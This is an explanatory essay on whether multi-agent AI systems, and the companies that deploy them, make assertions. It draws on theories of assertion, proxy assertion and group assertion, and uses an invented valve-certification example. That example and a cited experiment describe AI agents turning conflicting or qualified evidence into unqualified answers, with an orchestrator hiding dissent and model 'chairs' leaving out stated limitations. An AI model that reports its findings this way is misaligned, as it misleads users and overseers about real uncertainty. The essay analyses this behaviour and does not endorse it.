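# What Counts as an Assertion by a Multi-Agent AI System

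## What is an assertion, and what does a multi-agent AI system put out?

An assertion is a speech act (something a speaker does by using words) in which the speaker presents something as true and becomes answerable for it. Stating, claiming and affirming are much the same act. In ordinary talk, groups assert things as well as individuals, as when a company states that its product is safe or a committee reports that a minister misled it. A group assertion belongs to the group as such and not only to one of its members.

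A multi-agent AI system is software in which several agents divide a job among themselves. Each agent is a language model that does its part with tools such as web search. The user usually sees one answer, but the agents also write many other texts, to each other or to no one in particular, and some of these may contradict the answer. Which of all these texts, if any, is a claim by the system as a whole depends partly on what an assertion is and partly on what such systems produce.

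### Assertion and its neighbours

Whether someone has asserted something depends on more than the words they use. MacFarlane (2011), in *What Is Assertion*, gives the example "Bill will close the window". A speaker might say this to practise English pronunciation, to assert that Bill will close the window, or to ask Bill to do it.

Marsili's *The definition of assertion* sets three conditions for an assertion. The speaker must utter an expression with a certain content, thereby present that content as true, and take on a commitment to it. The commitment has two parts. The first, which Marsili calls accountability, is that if the content is false, other people may criticise the speaker, whose reputation as an informant may suffer. The second, discursive responsibility, is that the speaker must defend the claim or take it back if someone asks "Is that true?" or "How do you know?"

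One test for an assertion is whether the speaker has to answer the question "How do you know?" Someone who says flatly that Luca kissed Mara does, but someone who says "I guess Luca kissed Mara" can dismiss the question, because a guesser never claimed to know. Marsili requires both parts of the commitment because a speaker can have one without the other. A man at a staff dinner might bet aloud that two absent colleagues are having an affair, though he knows the innocent reasons for their absence. The others may blame him for saying something false, but he hasn't asserted it, because he only offered a guess and doesn't have to prove it. A competitive debater who must argue for a thesis he openly rejects isn't asserting it either, because nobody may blame him if it is false.

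Supposing involves neither part. "Assume that valve V is certified" gives listeners no reason to ask how the speaker knows. The same goes for an if-clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives an example in the spirit of the logician Gottlob Frege, in which someone who says that if it is raining there will be umbrella sellers in the street asserts the whole conditional but not that it is raining. People who are quoting or acting can also say whole sentences without committing themselves to them. An actor who says on stage that he is in the biology department has not told the audience where he actually is.

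Of the speech acts close to assertion, the one that matters most for AI systems is the attributed report, which passes on someone else's claim without making it one's own. A speaker who says "The laboratory says that valve V is certified" is answerable for whether the laboratory said so, not for whether the valve is certified. An attributed report is easy to confuse with an assertion that rests on someone else's word. On Marsili's account, a speaker who has asserted something may meet a challenge by pointing to the person she relied on. She has still asserted it, though, and if the laboratory was wrong, so was she. When the agent that writes a system's answer learned everything from other agents, it matters a great deal whether that agent is asserting their claims or only reporting them.

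The philosopher Peter Pagin offers a counterexample to defining assertion by answerability alone, without "presents as true": "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed." The speaker has made herself answerable for that proposition, but if Socrates did exist, she still said nothing false. Marsili accepts the point, with some reservations, and so keeps the extra condition. But that condition isn't enough on its own, because guesses also present their content as true in a way. So, in a still weaker sense, does an obsolete label on a bottle, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Machine output may resemble the label, in that it displays a true-or-false sentence that nobody is answerable for.

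### Four families of theory

Marsili's definition is one of many. MacFarlane sorts the accounts of assertion in the literature into four broad categories in *Papers*, his annotated list of publications.

On the first view, to assert something is to express an attitude, normally belief. Liars assert things too, so a speaker can express a belief without having it. In Kent Bach and Robert Harnish's version, the speaker intends the hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think that the speaker has the belief. One piece of evidence for the view is that "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" seems self-defeating, even though it could be true. For a machine's output, an attitude theorist would look for a belief-like state that the text expresses, or at least for something that gives readers a reason to ascribe one.

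The second family treats assertion as a move in a rule-governed practice, as castling is a move in chess. Timothy Williamson's candidate for the rule is that one must assert something only if one knows it; rivals replace knowledge with truth, justification or belief. An utterance that is subject to the rule counts as an assertion even if it breaks the rule. Philosophers still disagree about which rule is correct, and experiments on ordinary speakers have given conflicting results, with the more recent ones favouring justification over knowledge. A theorist of this kind would ask whether a machine's output is subject to the rule, so that a user could rightly fault it if no knowledge or evidence supported it.

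The third approach comes from Robert Stalnaker. Let C be the set of possible worlds in which everything the parties to a conversation presuppose is true. If one party asserts that p and the others accept it, the worlds in which p is false are removed, leaving C ∩ p. On this approach, an assertion is a proposal to make that update. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that assuming something for the sake of argument has the same effect, so the model alone does not single out assertion. When the approach is applied to a machine, the question is whether the parties go on to treat the content of its output as settled. This is more complicated in a multi-agent system, because the agents can presuppose things among themselves that the user has never seen.

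On the fourth view, to assert something is to commit oneself to it. Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting to taking a binding oath. Robert Brandom holds that the speaker takes on a duty to defend the assertion, and adds that the hearer gains permission to claim whatever follows from it. Applying this view to a multi-agent system means looking for a party, either the system or someone behind it, that must defend the output or withdraw it.

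The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) instead lists six main answers, including a grammatical view on which declarative sentences mark out assertions. On that view, nearly every line of an AI system's records would contain an assertion, which seems far too many. MacFarlane explores how each of his four answers might explain the facts that motivate the others, so they need not exclude each other. The commitment view bears most directly on whom a customer can hold to a statement, and Marsili's definition is largely a commitment view with "presents as true" added. Whether a machine can meet any of these conditions is a separate dispute.

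### How an orchestrated system works

The systems discussed here share a basic design. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides a task among subagents and combines the results they report. A writing agent turns the reports into the final answer, and an interface agent exchanges messages with the user. A log stores the agents' messages, reasoning text and actions. The deployer is the company or person that runs the system and offers it to others.

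A well-documented case is the Research feature of Claude, a family of language models from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the sequence:

1. A user submits a query. A lead agent works out a strategy and saves its plan to an external memory, because the system cuts off the lead agent's working text once it passes 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).
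2. The lead agent creates subagents and gives each an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. Simple fact-finding needs only one; complex research may use more than ten.
3. The subagents search independently, assess what they find and return condensed findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. If so, it creates further subagents or revises its strategy.
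5. A separate citation agent goes through the documents and the research report and finds the places where citations belong.
6. The user receives the report with its citations.

The subagents in this design could not confer with each other, and the lead agent could not steer them while they worked, so the system did not reach agreement through discussion, as a committee might. The designers also could not assume that the subagents were answering the same question. When the lead agent in an early version told them only to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. People accept these limitations because the system performs better. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, it beat a single agent by 90.2%, though it used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

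Real systems do not always give each role to a separate agent. In the Research feature, the lead agent is both orchestrator and writing agent, and the citation agent works on the report after the lead agent finishes. Anthropic also recommends that subagents save some kinds of output, such as code or reports, directly to an external file system and give the orchestrator only a reference, to avoid a "game of telephone" in which content degrades at each retelling. A passage can therefore reach the finished product without the orchestrator rewriting it, and perhaps without the orchestrator reading it in full.

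The engineers logged what the agents did partly out of necessity. Users complained that agents missed obvious information, and the engineers could not see why until they added full tracing. Anthropic says it monitors patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions without monitoring the contents of individual conversations, so what a company stores may be quite different from what its staff read.

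This general design is still in use. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, find it in commercial coding agents and open-source software, where several subagents do their parts at the same time and one agent above them writes the answer from what they send back.

### The valve

The problem is easier to see in an invented example that is simpler than any of these products. A manufacturer deploys a system that answers customers' questions. A customer asks whether valve V is certified for outdoor use. Under the manufacturer's rules, a valve is certified for outdoor use exactly when its body has passed a corrosion test and its seals have passed a frost test. Three subagents, the checking agents, each judge both conditions from the test records.

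| Who produces it | Text | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | "Is valve V certified for outdoor use?" | Interface agent, which forwards it to the orchestrator |
| Orchestrator | Instructions to judge both conditions and give reasons | The three checking agents |
| Checking agents | Three reports, each with a finding on corrosion, a finding on frost, and reasons | Orchestrator |
| Orchestrator | "Both conditions met." | Writing agent |
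| Writing agent | Draft: "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use" | Interface agent |
| Interface agent | "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use" | Customer |

The log holds a copy of all this, along with the reasoning text that the agents produced on the way.

Now suppose that the three reports conflict on at least one condition, with one checking agent writing "met" and another "not met". The orchestrator omits the disagreement from its one-line finding, and the customer gets an unqualified yes. Someone could later quote a dissenting report from the log, produced by the same system in the same minute, that implies the valve is not certified. If every sentence in the log is an assertion by the system, the system contradicted itself while answering a single question. If only the message sent to the customer counts, the system never asserted that there was any doubt, even though its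 log records the disagreement.

The draft raises a different difficulty because it matches the sent answer word for word. If the interface agent had crashed before sending it, the sentence would still be in the log, but the customer would have no answer. So the draft and the answer must differ in something other than wording or content, as in the example of Bill and the window.

A gap between reports and answer also occurs outside the invented case. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues had language models play the chair of a British parliamentary committee and write a report from witnesses' written evidence. They attached two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted scope, to one main claim from each of two witnesses. When the chairs cited these claims, they left out both limitations 20% to 65% of the time, depending on the model. Explicitly reminding the models of the chair's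 duties made these failures less common but did not eliminate them. The evidence was fixed in advance and did not come from live subagents, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often a commercial product does this. They do show current models turning qualified evidence into unqualified statements at the step where an orchestrated system produces its answer.

The customer can challenge only the interface agent, which judged nothing and received only a finished sentence. The checking agents looked at the evidence, but the customer will never exchange a message with them. This kind of separation is familiar among people and need not prevent an assertion. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* cites a 2017 news report in which Barack Obama denies, through his spokesperson Kevin Lewis, having ordered surveillance of any American citizen. Lewis repeated a prepared statement, and the journalist credited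 the assertion to Obama. But Obama had authorised Lewis to speak for him, and the audience knew it. In the valve system it is not obvious who has authorised what, or whether the interface agent speaks for the team of agents or for the manufacturer.

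## Can an AI system assert anything at all?

If software can't assert anything, then no agent in the valve system has told the customer that valve V is certified, and neither has the team. Most philosophical work on this question concerns chatbots that run on a single language model. A team of agents inherits whatever problems its members have, so this section covers single chatbots first.

### Function and sanction

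According to Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025), an entity can assert only if it produces outputs with a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if its job is to be true or informative. Whether a language model's outputs have this function depends on how the model was trained. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. If training stops there, the job of its outputs is arguably just to be statistically probable. Such a model might continue "Valve V is" with "certified for outdoor use" because product brochures usually do, and the output would have done its job even if the valve were not certified. Most developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. If that purpose is correctness or groundedness (roughly, support from source documents),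 the outputs may acquire the function of being true. Butlin and Viebahn therefore hold that merely pre-trained models fail this requirement and that models fine-tuned for groundedness or correctness may meet it. A manufacturer is unlikely to let a merely pre-trained model answer its customers, so descriptive function is probably not the obstacle in the valve case.

Sanction is the harder requirement. Butlin and Viebahn derive it from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn place on it:

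- The people who deal with the speaker keep track of its credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the tracking condition, since users can notice how often a given chatbot is right. Some may also be sensitive to this tracking, because people rate a model's answers during fine-tuning and the ratings reshape its dispositions. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that even advanced chatbots have no interests that could be harmed. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a wrong reading. People track its credibility and it responds to them, yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it. Butlin and Viebahn don't define interests, but they suggest that to have them, a system would probably have to be conscious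 or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either requirement.

The negative conclusion depends entirely on the claim that assertion requires interests, which one can question. The commitment in Marsili's definition doesn't obviously require them, since users can criticise a chatbot, and its reputation can suffer, without the chatbot minding. Butlin and Viebahn use the thermometer to argue for a stricter requirement, since "criticising" a device with no interests looks like just another way of adjusting it. Companies meet this requirement more easily, because a manufacturer that misleads its customers loses sales.

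### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think that both sides have a strong case. In favour of chatbot assertion, they point out that some outputs have the function of informing people. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words. People worry about a false sentence in an answer in a way they don't about one in a short story they requested, which makes sense only if the answer presents something as fact. Chatbots also behave much as asserters do. They defend what they have written, give reasons for it, mostly avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it when someone shows that it is wrong.

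Critics object that chatbots don't understand their outputs, lack beliefs and intentions, can't reason about what their audience thinks, and aren't bound by the norms of assertion. Anyone who denies that chatbots assert must explain why they seem to, while anyone who thinks they do must answer all four objections. Cappelen and Dever propose avoiding this dilemma by replacing human-centred theories of assertion with a more abstract one, but Williams and Bayne reply that nobody has yet produced such a theory and shown it to be better.

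Williams and Bayne propose a middle category. When a toddler is asked what she did today and says "zoo!", it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, because she has only part of what assertion requires, and her grasp of that part is shaky. They call her a proto-asserter, as one might call a child who manages a few hesitant steps a proto-walker. They argue that the objections to chatbot assertion mostly show that chatbots, too, have only part of what assertion requires. For instance, they cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark (2024) on two models from the LLaMA family. Certain directions in the models' internal activity tracked whether a statement was true, and pushing the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. That is at least somewhat like having beliefs. Chatbots also partly satisfy the requirement on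 sanction, meeting two of its three conditions.

This doesn't include the thermometer, they say, because it can't explain its readings or switch between different uses of language. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022) raise the more basic doubt that promising and asserting may not come in degrees, though the developmental cases make degrees plausible. Models have become far more capable since 2024, which bears on understanding and on reasoning about an audience, but better test scores don't show that a model has interests.

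Nobody holds a toddler accountable for saying "zoo!" If an AI system is likewise only a proto-asserter, it is unclear what the valve customer could demand from it after a wrong answer.

### Missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that these outputs make no claims, because words on a particular occasion get their meaning partly from the speaker's intentions, and language models have no intentions of the right kind.

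Suppose that Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though the most reasonable interpretation for her listeners was different. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model produces these sentences without any intention, there is no fact about who was wearing whose glasses, and the model has asserted nothing. They extend the argument to all language, because sounds and marks mean something only under a convention, and it takes a speaker's intention to determine which convention is in force. For example,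 "boot" means footwear to a Canadian and part of a car to a Briton.

The valve answer has a similar gap. "Certified" might mean that the valve meets the manufacturer's own rules or that an outside body has approved it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention in passing that a model's output might take its meaning from the user's prompt, and the answer does repeat the customer's words. But if the customer meant outside approval, the answer would then make a claim that none of the three checking agents checked.

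The best reply, in Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?*, challenges the intentions that Paul Grice's theory of meaning requires. On Grice's account, a speaker intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. Leighton argues that this demands too much of language in general. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie has no such intentions, and an official's "I hereby sentence you" gets much of its meaning from the official's role. Maps have no intentions either, yet people draw inferences from them and judge them correct or incorrect. Also, the people who design and deploy a model do have intentions, and its outputs can express them. In the valve case, the manufacturer wrote the rules for "certified for outdoor use" and set up the system to apply them, which seems enough to settle what the answer means.

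Leighton's reply supports the view that the model's answer has meaning, but not that the model asserts it. He distinguishes responding to norms from owning them, and credits models only with responding, which they do when they adjust to a correction. Owning norms means treating one's claims as commitments for which others can hold one accountable. He also grants that a strict follower of Grice could treat a model that carries human intentions as the instrument of a human speaker.

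### Missing respect

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues on moral grounds that present-day models can't assert. When an assertion succeeds, he says, the hearer gains knowledge because the speaker cares about getting things right for the hearer. He calls this attitude discursive respect, a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. In his view, asserting requires the ability to transmit knowledge in this cooperative way, which in turn requires discursive respect, and present-day models are incapable of it.

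The claim that models lack discursive respect needs the most support, and Almotahari argues for it indirectly. He holds that if two parties share a project that depends on cooperation and one respects the other, the other must return that respect or is mooching. Someone who walks off while a conversational partner is mid-sentence owes an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is mid-sentence owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot never had discursive respect for the user. He adds that models produce falsehoods because they are trained to produce plausible text without reference to truth, but that describes pre-training better than it describes the fine-tuning that Butlin and Viebahn discuss.

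Almotahari considers the objection that a sufficiently reliable model could give people knowledge without respecting anyone. He answers that macaques also pass on information through reliable signals, and that this is a different way of giving knowledge. A better objection starts from an exception he accepts. Adults may have discursive respect for very young children who owe them none in return, because the difference in ability makes the uneven arrangement fair. A system that reads the test records for a customer in seconds might have a similar relationship with the customer. If so, the fact that the customer owes the system no respect wouldn't prove that the system lacks respect for the customer. Almotahari could answer that talk with small children isn't ordinary cooperative conversation, whereas a chatbot's users read its replies as they would an adult's.

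Even if his argument succeeds, its scope is narrower than it seems, because he reserves "assertion" for a particular way of transmitting knowledge and accepts that the everyday word covers declarative talk much more broadly. Someone who wants to know who must answer for "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use" isn't asking whether the speaker cared.

### Asserting through a machine

These objections all concern what the machine lacks. Arora (2024), in *Proxy Assertions and Agency*, avoids them by treating machine utterances as proxy assertions, which the designer or deployer makes through the machine. The idea goes back to Philip Nickel (2013), who compares a talking machine with an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. He is responsible for what she says. Nickel says ultimate responsibility for artificial speech lies with "persons or companies, or with nobody at all". Such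 a proxy needn't have beliefs or interests, and Arora accepts that even talking clocks make proxy assertions.

Williams and Bayne argue that when someone chats with a general-purpose chatbot, no person or company is an obvious principal, since an algorithm generates each reply and no human looks at it. The principal is clearer in Green and Michel's example of a police department that deploys an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever it issues. The valve system resembles the police case, because the manufacturer deploys it to answer questions about the manufacturer's own valves.

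The other difficulty, which Williams and Bayne take from Butlin and Viebahn, also applies to the valve system. Someone who reads out a script is only a conduit for the principal's assertion. A representative who is free to interpret the principal makes their own assertions about what the principal believes, and so needs all the capacities that machines may lack. A chatbot seems to be more than a conduit, but if it is a representative, every earlier objection applies again.

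The valve system has no script, since nobody at the manufacturer wrote or approved the sentence that the customer received. But a system can be free to work out an answer without being free to interpret its principal. A shop is responsible for the total its till prints, even though no employee calculated it. Similarly, the manufacturer set the certification rule in advance and left the system to apply it. Authority, the subject of Ludwig's theory of proxies, determines when advance approval is enough to make a machine's words the company's own.

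### One agent or many?

Butlin and Viebahn's requirement of sanction assumes that there is one thing to sanction, which is less clear when a system has several agents. Suppose valve V fails in its first frost. The customer will trust "the manufacturer's assistant" less, but that name covers an interface agent that forwarded a sentence, a writing agent that phrased it, and an orchestrator that left out a dissenting report. The orchestrator made the mistake, but the customer has never dealt with that agent. Any improvement will probably come from an engineer rewriting the orchestrator's instructions.

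Engineers could build sanctions into the team itself. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) lists norms of accountability, including norms for answerability, responsibility for a task, keeping logs, and choosing sanctions and remedies. It suggests that open multi-agent systems might need to encode these norms explicitly. An orchestrator might, for instance, give less weight to a checking agent whose past findings were wrong. This would supply tracking and sensitivity within the team, but it would not give any agent an interest in its own credibility, so the difficulty with the thermometer would remain.

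Whether the team behaves as one agent is easier to answer. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) provides a formal test. A group counts as an agent when we can correctly predict what it does by treating its joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal.

1. Build a detailed causal model with a variable for each decision and outcome. Behind each variable is a mechanism, the rule that produces its value. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's policy.
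2. Build a simpler model in which a single decision-maker replaces the group.
3. Specify two translations. One, τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. The other, ω, turns interventions on the detailed mechanisms, such as a change in someone's payoff, into interventions on the simple ones.
4. Check that the models agree. For every intervention y that ω covers, including no intervention at all, the following must hold, where V and V* are the variables of the detailed and the simple model:

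   P(τ(V); y) = P*(V*; ω(y))

Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and applying it in the simple model. The single decision-maker must also be rational. On the main version of the test, this means it must choose a policy that maximises the expected value of some utility function (a numerical measure of its goal), whatever the other mechanisms are.

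Anything would pass the last step if it were assigned a constant utility function, because every policy would then be equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

Jørgensen and colleagues' simplest example is a learning system with two parts. An actor chooses actions to get a high score from a critic, and the critic tries to predict the reward each action will bring. Neither part aims at the reward. They prove that a model with one agent that maximises the reward is nevertheless a valid simplification of the pair, so a group can have a goal that none of its members has.

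Whether a group can be modeled as a single agent can depend heavily on how its members' choices are combined. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on how much their countries would pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Their baseline always predicted the levels from before the change. The error was 95.0% smaller than the baseline's under a voting scheme that charges people for the effect of their votes on others, and 88.6% smaller when the median vote decided. When a randomly chosen citizen dictated the outcome, the error was 9.3% larger. Part of that failure may come from the difficulty of learning the translation ω, and the simulation involved no language models. Still, the results suggest that an orchestrator that weighs all three reports is a better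 candidate for part of a single agent than one that picks a report at random.

In the valve system, let a wrong "no" carry a loss of 1 and a wrong "yes" a loss of c, and let p be the probability, given the reports, that the valve meets both conditions. A single agent that minimises expected loss says yes exactly when (1 − p)c < p, or equivalently when p > c/(1 + c). With c = 1, it says yes if the valve is more likely than not to qualify. With c = 9, it says yes only if p is above 90%. If the system's answers shift in this way when the manufacturer changes c, and the single-agent model also predicts the effects of other changes, the team behaves as one agent that minimises expected loss. If the orchestrator follows the majority of the reports whatever c is, and the checking agents never learn of c, raising c does not change the system's answers.

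Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if the mechanisms of all its members are fixed, so that no change elsewhere alters them, if the simple model keeps distinct inputs to the decision distinct, and if every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model. This could matter for deployed systems, whose models typically do not keep learning while they answer customers. A modeller who treats each agent's frozen policy as its mechanism may find no collective agent in the valve system. If the modeller also includes the engineers who rewrite instructions after complaints, the responsiveness may return, but the collective agent would then be partly human and resemble the manufacturer closely.

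A team that passes Jørgensen and colleagues' test can be treated as one thing when predicting its behaviour. They don't claim that this is all agency involves, and a utility function that predicts behaviour doesn't show that anything is good or bad for the team. A customer can therefore use the test to find out whether one party is behind the answer, but not whether that party could be sanctioned in Butlin and Viebahn's sense.

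### Three readings of the valve answer

On one reading, the system asserts the answer "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use." The team of agents is then the speaker and must defend the answer or withdraw it. This reading is correct only if the team is unified enough to count as one party and Butlin and Viebahn are wrong about interests. Anyone who follows Williams and Bayne would say instead that the system proto-asserts the answer.

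Another reading is that the deployer makes the assertion through the system. The manufacturer is the principal and the system is its proxy, so a customer whose valve cracks in the frost can hold the manufacturer responsible for saying the valve was certified. The agents don't need to have interests or form a single agent, since a company can speak through a disorganised department. But the manufacturer must have authorised the system to answer such questions, so this reading is more plausible for the valve system than for a general-purpose chatbot that someone asks about valves.

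It is also possible that nobody asserts the valve answer. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but that users make believe they have meaning and can still gain knowledge of the world by doing so. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to make-believe: people assess machine outputs as they keep track of who is committed to what, but the machine does no such tracking and has no standing of its own. On the view that nobody asserts the answer, many users are mistaken about what they are doing. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues, partly from introspection and partly from how people argue with chatbots and cite them, that users in ordinary conversation treat the answers as testimony by default. If nobody asserted the valve answer, the customer could still complain that the manufacturer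 had supplied a faulty source of information, as with a badly calibrated gauge, but not that anyone had told them something false.

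## When does one speaker's statement count as the group's?

If the manufacturer makes its claims through the valve system, some rule must determine when one agent's statement counts as the company's. The simplest candidate is the deflationary view that a group asserts something if and only if suitable members assert it. Deflationists still have to say which members are suitable and in what circumstances, but they need no theory of assertion beyond the one for individuals.

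Disagreement within a group makes this view somewhat harder to defend. In *Collective Speech Acts*, Meijers imagines a press conference at which NASA's management team says it believes a space shuttle is safe enough to launch. Managers with doubts would not say "I believe that the shuttle is safe", but they are willing to say "we believe" once the team has taken that position. A deflationist could answer that only the managers without doubts are suitable members, but this works only if at least one member asserts what the group asserts.

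### A disease nobody has heard of

Lackey argues in *Group Assertion* (2018) that a group can assert something that none of its members asserts, a view she calls inflationary. In her example, the tobacco company Philip Morris hires an outside spokesperson and tells her that its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. At a press conference, someone asks her whether smoking causes disease X. Nobody at Philip Morris has ever heard of disease X, but she replies on the company's behalf that smoking does not cause it. Lackey concludes that Philip Morris has asserted this, although none of its members has.

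The example is invented, but spokespeople ordinarily have this freedom. Journalists ask them questions that nobody prepared for. A lawyer makes legal points that her clients could not have made themselves, and she doesn't clear every sentence with them first.

Lackey argues that a spokesperson asserts nothing herself, which would rule out a deflationist's fallback claim that the company's assertion is simply the spokesperson's, whether or not she is a member. When the head of a university department tells the administration about the department's hiring plans, her job is to report what the department thinks, whatever she believes herself, and the department could complain if she gave her own view instead. If the administration asks for reasons, the department owes them, and she may have to go back and find out what they are. Townsend, in *Group assertion and group silencing*, adds that only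 the speaker can retract an assertion. Nobody can retract a sister's assertions, but a company can retract what a former spokesperson said, often through her replacement.

This argument isn't conclusive, because people blame a press secretary who knowingly passes on a falsehood, which suggests she answers for it in some way. Lackey could say that they blame her for helping the company lie, as they might blame an accountant who helped it cheat. Ball, in *Critical Notice*, accepts that a non-member's words can be the group's assertion. But he suggests that on such a view, group assertion can still depend entirely on individuals, provided that some of them are outside the group.

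Lackey's reply matters for machines even if it doesn't settle that dispute. If a spokesperson doesn't assert anything herself, she may not need the interests or beliefs that critics say chatbots lack, and a machine without them might still serve as a spokesperson.

### Lackey's two definitions

Lackey distinguishes two ways in which groups assert. One is coordinated group assertion, in which the members coordinate their individual acts so that they all reasonably intend to convey something together by those acts. Her example is a stranded tour group whose members arrange the words "We Need Help" in the sand. A research team that composes a sentence together in a shared document also qualifies. If each researcher writes a separate part instead, the result is only a collection of individual assertions.

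Authority-based group assertion is much more common, and Lackey treats it as the central kind. A group G asserts that p in this way if and only if p belongs to some domain (a range of topics) and one or more spokespersons meet three conditions:

1. They reasonably intend to convey p through the communicable content of what they say or do.
2. They have the authority to convey information in that domain.
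3. They act as they do because of their authority as G's representatives.

The first condition allows nods and other gestures. It mentions communicable content because a singer might convey that she is a soprano by singing "I have a soprano voice" in a soprano voice, where her tone provides the information. The word "reasonably" excludes hopeless attempts, such as Philip Morris trying to tell the public its name by winking. Otherwise the condition is easy to meet. As Townsend explains, Lackey's speaker need not intend to affect an audience or even to have one, so a diary entry can qualify. Townsend objects that a speaker whose audience refuses to take her words as an assertion may have been silenced, and that Lackey's account has trouble explaining this. The objection doesn't affect the valve case, because the customer takes the answer as an assertion.

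The second condition limits a spokesperson's freedom. Someone with the authority to speak for a company about the safety of smoking may not have the authority to speak for it about its finances. For Lackey, the spokesperson must actually have this authority, but it need not be morally legitimate or recognised by the audience.

The third condition is about the capacity in which the spokesperson speaks. Suppose he tells his wife on holiday that the company ignored sound evidence about the dangers of smoking. The topic may be within his authority, but he is speaking as a husband, so the company has asserted nothing.

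### Rogue and bad spokespersons

Spokespersons sometimes say things their principals would never have wanted them to say. Lackey's definition separates cases where the spokesperson fails its conditions from cases where the spokesperson meets them but does the job badly.

A rogue spokesperson fails the second or third condition. Philip Morris's spokesperson would be a rogue if she announced that the company's favourite film was *Citizen Kane*, since she is authorised to speak only about the safety of smoking. Lackey's other example is a bumbling whistleblower, a spokesperson who tries to expose the company's deceptions but is so clumsy that she says exactly what it wants her to say, that smoking is safe. Her words match the company's view and fall within her domain, but she is not speaking as its representative, so the assertion is hers and not the company's.

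A bad spokesperson meets all the conditions but, through incompetence or negligence, fails to say what the group intends. A spokesperson for Philip Morris might miss an obvious inference from the company's other views and answer that smoking does cause disease X, or she might pay no attention at board meetings and say that it causes emphysema. Philip Morris has still asserted these things, even if every member protests afterwards. Lackey compares this to a mediocre lawyer accepting a settlement that the client did not want. The client, who should have chosen a better lawyer, has still accepted the settlement.

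A company can disavow a rogue's statement as never having been its own, and may fire her, but it has to retract a bad spokesperson's statement, and may send her for training. Lackey likens the first case to words spoken under hypnosis, which the speaker can disown entirely, and the second to words spoken while drunk, which the speaker may have to take back and apologise for the next morning.

Lackey's view can leave an audience unsure whether a company has made a claim. Two Philip Morris spokespersons at the same press conference could answer the same question with "Smoking causes emphysema", one as a whistleblower and the other out of carelessness. On Lackey's view, only the careless one has made an assertion for the company, but the journalists cannot tell from the words alone which one that is.

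### Accounts that start from the group's intention

Justin Hughes gave an earlier account in his 1984 article *Group Speech Acts*, and Meijers sets out its four conditions. First, a group must intend to perform a certain speech act, and the utterance must convey that intention. Second, the speaker must know, or believe that he knows, what the group intends and that his words convey it. Third, the group must not object to his saying them on its behalf, and if it wants a particular person to say them, he must be that person. Fourth, he must be speaking for these reasons. In Meijers's summary, Hughes separates the group, or "intender", from the speaker, who need not belong to it.

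Hughes thinks an ideal group forms its intentions through free discussion that ends in consensus. He allows exceptions in emergencies, such as an SOS sent before the group has deliberated. Meijers objects that real groups rarely work like this. A negotiator or a president may have authority to settle the group's view alone. When such a person announces what the government believes, the announcement makes it the government's view, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

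Deborah Tollefsen's account also relies on the group's intention and its not objecting. In *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony*, she holds that a group's testimony is not always the testimony of some or all of its members, so she isn't a deflationist either. On her definition, as Lackey reports it, the group must reasonably intend to convey p and do so through a spokesperson or a written document. The group must not object, and any spokesperson must speak because of the group's intention and lack of objection. The setting must also be appropriate, and others must take the group to have given its assurance that p is true.

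Lackey's most important objections concern intention and the requirement that the group not object. No member of Philip Morris intends to convey anything about disease X. Unless the company can have an intention that none of its members has, Tollefsen must deny that it testified. The requirement not to object also has a timing problem, because the company can't object beforehand to an answer its spokesperson improvises. If a later objection counts, whether the company testified may depend on events years afterwards, and a company facing lawsuits could escape responsibility by objecting then.

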